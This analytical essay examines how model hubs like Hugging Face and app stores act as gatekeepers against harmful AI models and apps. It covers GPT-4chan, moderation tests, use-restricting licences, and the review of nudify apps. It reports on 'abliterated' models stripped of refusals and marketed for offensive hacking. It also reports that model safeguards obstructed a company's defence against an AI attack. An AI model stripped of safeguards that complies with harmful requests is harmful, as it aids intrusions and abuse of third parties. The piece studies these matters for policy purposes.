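# Model hubs and app stores as private gatekeepers for AI safety

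## What distribution platforms control

A distribution platform is a service through which people find and download software or AI models made by others. App stores, such as Apple's App Store and Google Play, offer programs for phones. Package registries, such as npm and PyPI, store reusable code that programmers build into their own work. Model hubs, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, hold trained AI models that users upload for others to download. The companies that run these services decide which products to carry, which makes them gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can prevent others' misconduct by withholding a service. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Zittrain (2006) credited intermediaries that "carry, host, or index others' content" with letting American law curb the worst online harms while regulating lightly.

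How much a platform can do about a harmful product depends on what the platform controls. It may only host the product's file and a page describing the product. It may also collect payments, deliver updates or run the product on its own computers.

### Three uploads

In August 2008, a month after Apple opened the App Store, the German developer Armin Heinrich began selling I Am Rich there, a $999.99 app that displayed a glowing red gem. Apple had approved the app, and it processed the payments and kept a commission. Eight people bought the app before Apple removed it from the store about a day later. That same month, Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed that the company could also disable apps already installed on phones.

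Package registries work much less formally. A programmer's tools fetch the packages a project needs, along with any packages those depend on, usually without anybody looking at the list. The npm package left-pad was eleven lines of code that added spaces or zeros to the front of a piece of text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, withdrew it in March 2016 after a quarrel with npm over the name of another package. Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, most of them indirectly, and their installations began to fail. npm restored it about two hours later. Programs that already had their own copies of the code kept working.

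*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an upload to a model hub in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, took an open language model called GPT-J and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. He named the result GPT-4chan, used it to run a bot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in a "playground" on the site. A graduate student tried it four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

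Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model might stay if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the playground and the one-click deployment. Staff later blocked all access to the model.

Kilcher had uploaded a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. GPT-J has about six billion of them. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. GPT-4chan was also a derivative model, meaning one made by altering another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of people and groups who do this work. Some fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new material. Others quantize it, storing each number less precisely so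 that the file is smaller and the model runs on a cheaper machine, or make small add-on files, called adapters, that change what an image model draws.

Many visitors lack the hardware to run a large model, so Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web apps that let them run a model from the browser. Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face charges by the hour for the machines that do the computing.

### Powers before and after a download

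The table shows the powers that the largest services usually have: Hugging Face, npm, PyPI and the two big app stores. Hugging Face has two columns because its powers over a file have little in common with its powers over a Space.

| Power | App store | Package registry | Model hub: weights file | Model hub: Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Yes, for new apps and updates | No; a package is normally public at once | No; a model is normally public at once | No; the app goes live once its owner publishes it |
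| Control of payment | Strong; the store usually collects the money and takes a commission | None; packages are free | None over downloads, which are free | Partial; the hub bills the owner for paid hardware |
| Control of updates | Strong; updates normally pass through the store | Partial; the registry can block a new version, but users can stay on an old one | None over copies that users already have | Strong; the hub can stop any version from running |
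| Disabling an item after download | Yes, on phones whose operating system the store's owner controls | No | No | Visitors download nothing; the hub can switch it off for everyone |
| Runs the product or stores a file | Delivers a file, which runs on the user's phone | Stores a file | Stores a file | Runs the product |

Apple and Google can control apps on a phone, as well as in their app stores, because they supply its operating system. The operating system determines which programs can start and communicates with the company. Google used this power in March 2011 to delete a batch of malicious apps that users had already installed on their Android phones.

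A model's weights file does not depend on the hub it came from. Once downloaded, it sits on the user's own disk, and a program can run it without contacting the hub. Hugging Face publishes Transformers, a library that many people use to run such files, but the library works offline and anyone can edit its open code. Deleting the original from the hub therefore prevents only later downloads from that page. People who downloaded GPT-4chan in its first days could keep it, rename it, train it further or pass it on.

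With a Space, by contrast, the visitor's browser sends a prompt to the hub's machine, which runs the model and sends back only the answer. If Hugging Face stops the machine, the next prompt gets no reply. But a Space often demonstrates a model whose weights can be downloaded from the same site. Closing the Space then shuts out only people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. Delangue's halfway proposal for GPT-4chan would have had this effect.

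Not every hub has both kinds of power. Gorwa and Veale catalogued eleven services in November 2023. All of them accepted models from users, but only eight let visitors query the models on the site. GitHub, the large code-sharing site, was among those that only stored files. Another was Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer network in which users pass files directly to one another. Such a network may have no operator who can refuse anything.

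A hub can also limit a model's distribution without deleting the file. Gating keeps the model listed but requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before downloading it. Delisting removes a model from search, rankings or the catalogue, whether or not the hub also deletes the file. Neither measure affects people who already have the file.

### How large the platforms are

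Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models in September 2026, along with 500,000 datasets and a million applications, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, which announced that month that it had agreed to buy the company. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* attributes the same numbers to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale counted a little over 300,000 models on the hub three years earlier, so it has added about 2,400 a day on average.

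Most of those models have hardly any users. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, when the hub held 1.88 million models. They counted one download per user per day and excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the models but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. The 2,875 models that had ever been among the 200 most downloaded in a week accounted for almost half of all downloads. A hub's staff could conceivably review a few thousand popular models by hand, but popularity is a poor guide to danger. For example, people began to object to GPT-4chan when it was only a curiosity.

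Popular models often come from someone other than the company that trained the original. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, among models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were among the most popular that year, had 9.6 percent under its own name. Download counts measure use imperfectly because some software automatically downloads the same old model every time it runs a test, so the researchers excluded older models from these figures.

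App stores are of a similar size. World Commerce Review's *Entry and competition in mobile app stores*, using data from 2023, puts Apple's store at 1.8 million apps and Google's at 3.6 million. Google has since removed many low-quality apps, so its figure is probably too high now. The article interprets the gap as a sign that some of Google's apps would fail Apple's criteria. That may be true, but many developers never make an iPhone version. Among package registries, npm holds well over two million packages and PyPI more than half a million.

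### Kraakman's four conditions

The question of whether the law should oblige gatekeepers to use their powers is older than these platforms. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined liability for private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers", such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people with no right to work in the country. An accountant who signs false accounts may not have stolen anything, but the fraudulent company would struggle to sell its shares without the signature.

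Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was justified only when four conditions hold: (1) direct penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter serious misconduct; (2) the gatekeeper's private incentives to intervene are too weak; (3) the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and (4) the law can induce the gatekeeper to do so at reasonable cost.

The threat of damages does little to deter someone who can vanish or has no money to pay. Heather Oberdorf, of Pennsylvania, bought a dog collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. While she was walking her dog, the ring on the collar broke, and the retractable leash sprang back into her face and blinded her in one eye. When she sued, neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. If the seller had been solvent and easy to find, an ordinary lawsuit might have been enough. A state cannot always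 make up for the weak threat of damages with harsher punishment, as Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers. If a small offence already carries the maximum sentence, an offender has no reason to stop short of a bigger one, and prison, unlike a fine, is expensive for the state. The Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* finds indirect liability attractive where the wrongdoer is out of reach and another party is well placed to detect or deter the act.

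Private incentives can sometimes make gatekeepers careful without any new law. An investment bank that markets a company's new shares has a reason to check the company, because the bank's reputation is at stake. If it passes off a bad company as a good one, investors will want a discount on the next shares it sells, even those of a sound company, and the bank will have to accept lower fees. Gerner-Beuerle (2009), in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*, accepts this reasoning only for competitive markets where customers can tell careful firms from careless ones. Auditing did not meet these conditions. After the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, four firms audited 78 percent of American public companies and 97 percent of those with sales above $250 million, so a large company that wanted to leave a careless auditor had three alternatives.

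Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that online platforms' incentives to prevent harm are further weakened because much of the harm falls on people outside a platform's network. For example, if a stranger pastes a woman's face into a pornographic video and she is not a customer of the site that shows it, the site loses no business by ignoring her. Huang's summary of Kraakman instead treats incentive as something that a suitable gatekeeper should already have. The two readings are compatible, since some existing incentive makes a gatekeeper easier to enlist, but a strong enough incentive would make legal intervention unnecessary.

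Whether a gatekeeper can reliably prevent wrongdoing depends on where else the wrongdoer can go. For example, a company that processes card payments for a website selling pirated films cannot stop the copying, but it can refuse the website's business. Wan, in *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability for Copyright Infringement*, argues that the threat of exclusion can deter infringers when the service is essential and the gatekeeper has a monopoly. But if other processors would readily accept the website, it can switch and keep selling the films, however diligent the first processor was.

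Dram shop liability in the United States is an example of a duty that the law can impose without unreasonable burden. A bar can be liable for the harm a customer does after its staff served him when he was already drunk or under age. The Community Guide's *Analytic Framework*, a diagram from an American public-health review, sets out a postulated chain of effects: owners and staff come to see a risk of being sued, they serve fewer drunk and under-age customers, people drink less to excess, and fewer of them crash their cars. The burden on the bar is easier to see than these effects, because the bartender is already in front of the customer and can look at his face or his identity card. A duty to find out what he had drunk elsewhere that evening would be much harder to meet, and some bars might respond by turning away sober people.

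Lawmakers have long feared that holding platforms liable would stifle innovation and lawful use. Spier and Van Loo would let this concern influence the kind of liability and the size of the damages, but they don't treat it as a reason for immunity. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a fault-based rule it pays only if it took too little care. Spier and Van Loo also argue that automated monitoring makes prevention more feasible than earlier advocates of immunity assumed.

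## Writing rules for models with lawful and harmful uses

Platforms wrote most of their content rules for posts, such as pictures and comments, which a moderator can check directly against the rules. Gorwa and Veale argue that such rules fit AI models badly, because a model can contain unlawful material and other people may also use it in ways its developer never considered.

### Models as content and as tools

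A model contains material in the sense that the right prompt will make the model reproduce it. GPT-J, the language model behind GPT-4chan, can reproduce at least 1 percent of its training data. If that data included an illegal document, and a simple prompt made the model reproduce it, Gorwa and Veale would treat the model much like a compressed copy of the document.

Models can also produce material that was not in their training data. A voice model can imitate a living person saying words she never said, and a language model can combine facts from several websites into a profile of a private citizen. A hub's staff could not find either by searching the training data, which they often cannot see. The law does not settle when such a model should be treated as the material it can produce. In England and Wales, a person can be liable over an intimate image that only appears to show the victim.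 Gorwa and Veale ask whether a model becomes equivalent to such an image when someone publishes it with a suitable prompt, or as soon as it has the latent ability to generate one.

The harm a model does as a tool depends on what people later ask it to do. The same language model can help a programmer find a bug or write new insults for a program that posts them all day.

Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a hub could act: the developer's intended uses, misuses the hub knows about, and uses the model makes possible. They compare these with legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest for a hub to judge, because staff can read the model's documentation or infer its purpose from its title. But a title shows only how the uploader presents the model, which may not be what it was built for. Judging purpose and presentation separately gives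 four tests that a rule can use: design, advertising, capability and use.

### What each test needs and misses

Under a design test, a hub removes a model if somebody built it for a forbidden purpose. GitHub's treatment of two deepfake programs roughly fits this test. DeepNude, a nudify app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes and worked only on women. After its creator withdrew it, other people uploaded copies to GitHub, which soon disabled them. GitHub left Faceswap up, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Faceswap's documentation ruled out "inappropriate content", although some contributors worked on it under anonymous accounts and evidently knew what people would do with it.

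When a hub judges a model by what it was designed to do, the best evidence is the training data and the developer's changes to the model, but hubs often have neither. This test also allows every general-purpose tool, however much harm people do with it.

Under an advertising test, staff judge a model by its name, description, tags and sample outputs. This evidence is easy to collect, since it sits on the hub's own pages and software can search it, but it is also easy to falsify. In 2023 Civitai promised that a human would review new images from models "marked as representing" a real person, but it relied on the uploader to mark them. Someone making sexual images of a neighbour would be unlikely to do so. The hub may also remove a dangerous model because a careful researcher labelled it honestly.

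GitHub's rule on AI tools covers both how a project is designed and how it is promoted. It bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. GitHub staff look at how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users. A project with a bland page would still break the rule if its maintainer explained in the discussion forum how to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

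A capability test measures what a model will produce, regardless of its developer's intent. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether to measure the model's skill at harmful tasks or its willingness to attempt them. Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that Anthropic measured both in its tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. A rule against skill would exclude the original GLM-5.3 along with its derivatives, while a rule against willingness would also exclude a weak model that complies with harmful requests but gives useless advice.

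Capability tests catch many ordinary models. Researchers who investigated Hugging Face found that most of its models would generate non-consensual deepfakes, according to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

Under a use test, a hub acts only after someone has misused a model and caused harm. The evidence comes from victims, journalists, police and security companies. Hugging Face has a button for flagging models that have been or could be misused, and its staff may make a flagged model harder to find. But a hub cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, and people can seldom tell from a fake photograph which model made it.

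### Hate speech, exploit code and hacking models

Unusually, GPT-4chan's developer had published the evidence of misuse himself, in a video about his bot. Hugging Face's terms at the time barred misleading or unlawful content and allowed the company to remove anything that concerned it, but gave no further guidance on models. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Researchers might have used this one to improve software that detects hate speech. Staff could not find a licence or a form of gating that would keep the model available only for research, so they blocked it for everybody.

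Hugging Face's first content policy, in August 2022, set clear guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of restrictions for all content. *Announcing our new Community Policy* made consent central, both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. Gorwa and Veale noticed that the list mixed several kinds of test without ranking them. Some entries covered content "designed" or "created for" a purpose, others covered content "used" for one, and many covered content that "promotes" something, which could refer to either design or use.

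GitHub had faced a similar problem with security research. In March 2021 it removed code that demonstrated how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. But Microsoft had released a fix, and researchers normally publish such demonstrations after a fix so that others can study the flaw and check their own systems. Many researchers were angry about the removal, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub. They could also point out that GitHub still hosted Metasploit, a toolkit that contains EternalBlue, the exploit used in the worldwide WannaCry ransomware attack.

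GitHub then published a draft policy under which it would remove malware tools "in support of ongoing and active attacks". After consultation, it adopted a narrower rule on the use of its own servers to deliver malware. Under the current version, GitHub allows research into vulnerabilities and exploits and will "assume positive intention". If attackers abuse a project very widely in an ongoing campaign run through the site, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring users to log in. It keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and project owners can appeal.

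GitHub's rule is a use test with a strong presumption in favour of the uploader. GitHub can apply it because it can see when its own servers deliver malicious files. A model hub has much less evidence of misuse, since an attacker needs to download the weights only once. GitHub also distinguishes between its services. It regards npm, which it owns, as a place for installing and running code rather than for research, so the same exploit is harder to justify there. A model hub could similarly have stricter rules for Spaces, where it runs the model itself, than for weights files.

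In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". "Abliterated" is a common tag for an uncensored model, a derivative altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the hub a month later. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another user's derivative also remained, with a description that included the phrase "built for offensive cybersecurity" and a claim that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

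The company's current policy, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". This wording might not cover an uncensored model with no stated purpose, because its developer may have designed it only to answer questions. It would almost certainly cover the model "built for offensive cybersecurity", unless staff accept that testing a client's defences is an authorised attack. The policy also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This clause fits a virus better than a language model, which generates code only when someone prompts it. On a broad reading, the clause would cover every competent coding model on the site.

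ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Hugging Face's policy also allows it to moderate material outside its list case by case, without defining the criteria or the notice an uploader will get. This lets staff respond to new kinds of models, but developers cannot tell in advance whether their models are allowed.

### The dispute over uncensored models

More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" in July 2026. The figure seems to come from ThreatDown's security report *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), which searched the hub's listings for five such terms and found 15,865 uploads. Merging duplicates left 6,644 distinct models, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown did not test whether the models behaved as labelled.

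Searching by name misses uncensored models whose names don't identify them as such. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead traced how models descend from one another and from shared training data, and identified more than 11,000 uncensored models. This total is not directly comparable with ThreatDown's, because ThreatDown merged re-uploads. A hub holds the same family records and could use them to find unlabelled uncensored models.

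Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a program that makes uncensored models, thinks hubs should leave such models alone. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he compared AI to a search engine and called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He objects to a handful of companies deciding what everybody else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

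Security workers have a more practical reason to want models that do not refuse. A tester checking whether an intruder could get into a network has to ask a model for much the same things as the intruder would. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models also help to catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said that police might use them to simulate attacks. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the safeguards of American models obstructed the company in July 2026 while it was defending itself against an autonomous AI attack. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model, though not an uncensored derivative. Refusals can therefore hamper defenders, but Hugging Face did not need a model with no safeguards at all.

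George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, objects that open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones, so anyone can have advanced capability "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". CrowdStrike, like ThreatDown, sells protection against such attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys", but he accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, does not think the benefits outweigh the risks, and adds that developers lose control of a model once they release it, as 何 reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026).

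Some evidence suggests that the safeguards matter. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism found almost no safeguards in abliterated models. Hunter worries less about the information than about the tone, since some of these models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan. There is less evidence of actual misuse. NPR's examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, and a forum user who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls.

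The two sides disagree most about how much difference a hub makes. Software can now uncensor a model automatically, so a determined criminal doesn't need to download an uncensored one. Woodward replies that offering thousands of finished models to everybody is different from leaving people to make their own. I find this persuasive for casual misuse, but much less so for organised crime.

The same software also weakens the case for leaving the models up, because professional testers can use it to make their own as easily as criminals can. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how such alterations work, would like a compromise that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

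### Five uploads under four tests

Suppose a hub forbids non-consensual intimate imagery, breaking into computers, and harassing people with hate speech. Its moderators receive five uploads and strictly apply each test to them on its own.

| Upload | Design | Advertising | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image editor | Keep; it edits any photograph | Keep; the page shows landscapes and furniture | Remove if it will undress a person in a photograph | Remove after the first proven misuse |
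| Add-on depicting a named adult actress | Unclear; it copies her face, perhaps for fan art | Keep if the page shows only ordinary portraits | Remove if it makes sexual images of her when combined with a suitable image model | Keep until someone traces an image to it |
| Uncensored chat model | Unclear; it answers everything, harmful or not | Keep; the page names no forbidden purpose | Remove if it helps with break-ins | Keep; people run it out of sight |
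| The same chat model, labelled for hacking | Unclear; the file is the same, but the label is evidence of purpose | Remove, unless the page limits it to authorised testing | Remove, as for the unlabelled copy | Keep; people run it out of sight |
| Research model trained on hate speech | Keep if the developer made it to improve detection | Keep; the page explains the research | Remove; it writes hate speech on request | Keep until someone uses it to harass people |

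The capability test could remove all five models, including the image editor, which probably has far more lawful users than the rest. The advertising test would remove only the model labelled for hacking, and its uploader could put it back under a new name the same day. Removal would still help somewhat, because a novice searching for a hacking model would no longer find that page.

Moderators would probably argue longest about an add-on whose own page is innocent but whose surroundings are not. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress whose file name did not mention pornography, but which sat in a directory with many models clearly meant for it. A moderator who looked only at the file name would keep the model, while one who followed GitHub's approach of judging a project in context would count the directory against it.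 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* recounts that Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, eventually avoided the question by banning all models of real people. Under that rule, moderators need only establish that a model depicts a real person, but the rule also excludes harmless portraits and political satire.

For the research model, the design and capability tests conflict, because a model that imitates hate speech well is useful both to people building a detector and to people who post hate speech. Gating would let the hub limit access to researchers, if someone verified who they were.

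A hub can use different tests for different harms. Where the harm is grave and lawful uses are few, it can base its rule on what a model is capable of. Hugging Face's policy already has something close to such a rule. Uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which labels this as a duty on Australian users. For hacking, a capability rule would block much more lawful use, because defenders and attackers want the same abilities. A hub might do better to remove models marketed for crime by their uploaders and restrict access to the most capable of the others.

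### Licences that restrict use

Developers can also set their own rules through use-restricting licences, which let people use a model on condition that they avoid certain purposes. The OpenRAIL family of licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbids uses such as predicting who will commit crimes and making realistic images of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. The share of the hub's models under these licences rose from 0.54 percent in late September 2022 to 9.81 percent four months later. Other developers wrote their own terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits using it to harm "living beings in any way", which is broad enough to rule out advice on pest control if taken literally.

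Hugging Face's 2023 policy restricted content that violates "an applicable License", so breaching a licence could lead to a takedown. That year the company removed a model that made Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited the licence of the voice software it used, which forbade religious and political activities. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the hub still carried models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden.

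Cases like this are rare, and Gorwa and Veale's analysis suggests several reasons. OpenRAIL governs what somebody does with a model after downloading it, which the hub cannot see, whereas an ordinary copyright licence governs copying, and a platform can see an unauthorised copy on its own pages. Even with evidence of the use, staff would have to decide whether an image is "realistic" or a song "political" under whichever licence the developer chose. A derivative may combine parts under several licences, each with its own list of forbidden uses. The developer has the legal right to enforce the terms but no duty to do so.

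Developers also say little about how they enforce their own rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published the uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions.

Gating makes a licence easier to enforce in court, because users have expressly accepted it and given their contact details. However, Gorwa and Veale found that hubs did not verify those details. A licence is most useful to a hub when a derivative model's page openly advertises a forbidden use. But if the hub's own policy includes an advertising test, its staff can remove that model without consulting the licence.

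## Reviewing apps before they are listed

Apple and Google check apps against their rules before listing them and again when developers update them, whereas model hubs usually apply their rules to models that are already public. Apple and Google both publish figures on their reviews, and outsiders have tested the results.

### From enrolment to update

Review starts with the developer, who must open an account before submitting an app. Google wants "a real, accountable identity behind every app", so that someone it has banned cannot easily return under another name. Apple says it refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025 (*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026).

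Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require the developer to submit the final version of the app. If the app has a login, they must provide a working demonstration account and keep the app's server running during the review. They must also describe every new feature specifically in notes to the reviewer. The developer writes the store page, answers the questions that determine the age rating, and declares which personal data the app collects.

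Software helps human reviewers decide where to look. Apple's systems search for malicious patterns, compare the app with others to find copies, and flag suspicious changes in updates. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. In 2025 it gave its human reviewers generative AI models to help find complex malicious patterns. Google also checks for common faults, such as a broken link to a privacy policy, before the developer submits the app.

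If a reviewer finds a violation and rejects a submission, the developer can change the app and try again. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had previously rejected, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Some developers keep getting rejected. In the thread *iOS App Review* on Apple's developer forum, one complained of receiving the same rejection despite every improvement. The reviewers thought the app shared personal data with another company's AI service without explaining what it sent or asking permission.

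Updates made up nearly 800,000 of Apple's rejections in 2025. Google also rechecks apps after it has listed them.

### What rejection counts leave out

The table shows the two companies' figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) and from Google.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions Apple reviewed | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
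| Submissions Apple rejected | 1.93 million (25%) | 2.09 million (23%) |
| Apps Google blocked for breaking its policies | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts Google banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Google blocked about a quarter fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024, and says that its protections are discouraging bad actors from trying. That may be right, but the number would also have fallen if Google's reviewers had missed more bad apps.

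To measure accuracy, a store would need to know how many harmful apps it approved and how many harmless ones it rejected. Suppose developers submit 1,000 apps, 100 of them harmful, and the store rejects 200. It may have rejected all 100 harmful apps and 100 harmless ones, or it may have rejected 200 harmless apps and approved every harmful one. The rejection rate is 20 percent either way. Someone could estimate these errors by testing a random sample of approved and rejected apps, but the companies' published totals don't include such estimates.

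Apple's totals also count submissions rather than apps, so an app that fails five times adds five rejections. Most rejections have little to do with safety. Reviewers cited the "performance" part of the guidelines, which covers crashes, unfinished apps and misleading descriptions, in 1.35 million rejections. They cited the safety part in 151,000, or 7 percent.

Removals are also a poor measure of what review missed. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud, 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps, and only 360 under its guideline on sexual and pornographic content. *Why Are Android Apps Removed from Google Play?* (Wang et al., 2018) compared the store's catalogue in 2015 and 2017 and found that almost half of the apps had disappeared or been replaced. Much of this turnover was not due to reviewers' mistakes, since developers also withdraw apps themselves.

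### Rules for generative AI apps

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps that produce text, images or video from a user's prompts. Developers must prevent their apps from generating content that Google forbids, such as material that exploits children, and must let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google's guidance also makes developers responsible for what their apps generate. These rules concern what an app can generate. Google also restricts what apps advertise, banning any that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank.

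Apple has relied more on general rules. Its guidelines prohibit pornography, hidden features and anything "just plain creepy". They also require apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to get the user's permission. Apple made this rule explicit in an update described in Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. Apple did not expressly ban apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery until October 2026, although it said its rule on pornography had always covered them.

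Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team, says he kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps "without a rulebook bad actors could lawyer around". *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as adding that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they saw.

### Two searches for nudify apps

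In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, investigated how many apps in the two stores could undress people in images. For *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, its staff searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked the apps to undress the women. With face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body.

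The group's second investigation, in April, examined how people find such apps. For the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, researchers opened new accounts and entered seven search terms, including "deepnude", "face swap" and "AI NSFW". They tested the top ten results for each term, adverts included, and recorded the stores' autocomplete suggestions.

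| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps on Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Nudify apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Downloads of the apps identified | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue of the apps identified | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removed by Apple after the findings | 27 (Apple said 28) | 15 |
| Removed by Google after the findings | 31 | 7 |

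The January total is 64 different apps because 38 were in both stores. The January and April figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers chose search terms that would lead to apps that can undress people, so the April result of 40 percent doesn't apply to image apps in general.

The stores' search suggestions and adverts made the apps easier to find. When a researcher typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, it suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and that search returned several nudify apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps and Google's to two. Both companies also sold adverts for apps that their own rules prohibited. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advert for a nudify app. On Google Play, a carousel of adverts included an app with a template called "AI remove clothes".

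The download and revenue figures do not measure abuse. A face-swapping app's download count includes both a man who puts himself in a film poster and a boy who puts a classmate's face on a naked body. Neither store publishes how often people use these apps to make fake nude images, and the stores may not know, because the developer's server usually processes the images.

The group also counted some apps without testing them. It used only free features, so where an app had none, researchers relied on the templates on its home screen. The researchers also counted apps that would show a woman in a bikini but not naked. The developer of one of these, Reface, replied that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant.

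Publicity changed some apps that stayed in the stores. In January, DreamFace made a video of a woman dancing topless, but when researchers tried again for the April report, it would only put her in a bikini. Bizo Mobile, the Polish developer of an app for trying on clothes, released a stricter Android version the day it replied to the group.

More apps kept turning up. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*), and Apple removed several nudify apps (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). By October, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". But researchers using the accounts of an imaginary 13-year-old boy still found 135 nudify apps (Tech Transparency Project, 2026,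 *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*).

Those 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, more than eleven times April's total. The researchers had widened their search to terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which probably accounts for most of the increase. Apple announced its new rule three days after the group asked it for comment. Some nudify apps that the stores removed during the investigation kept working on the test phones.

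### How the apps passed review

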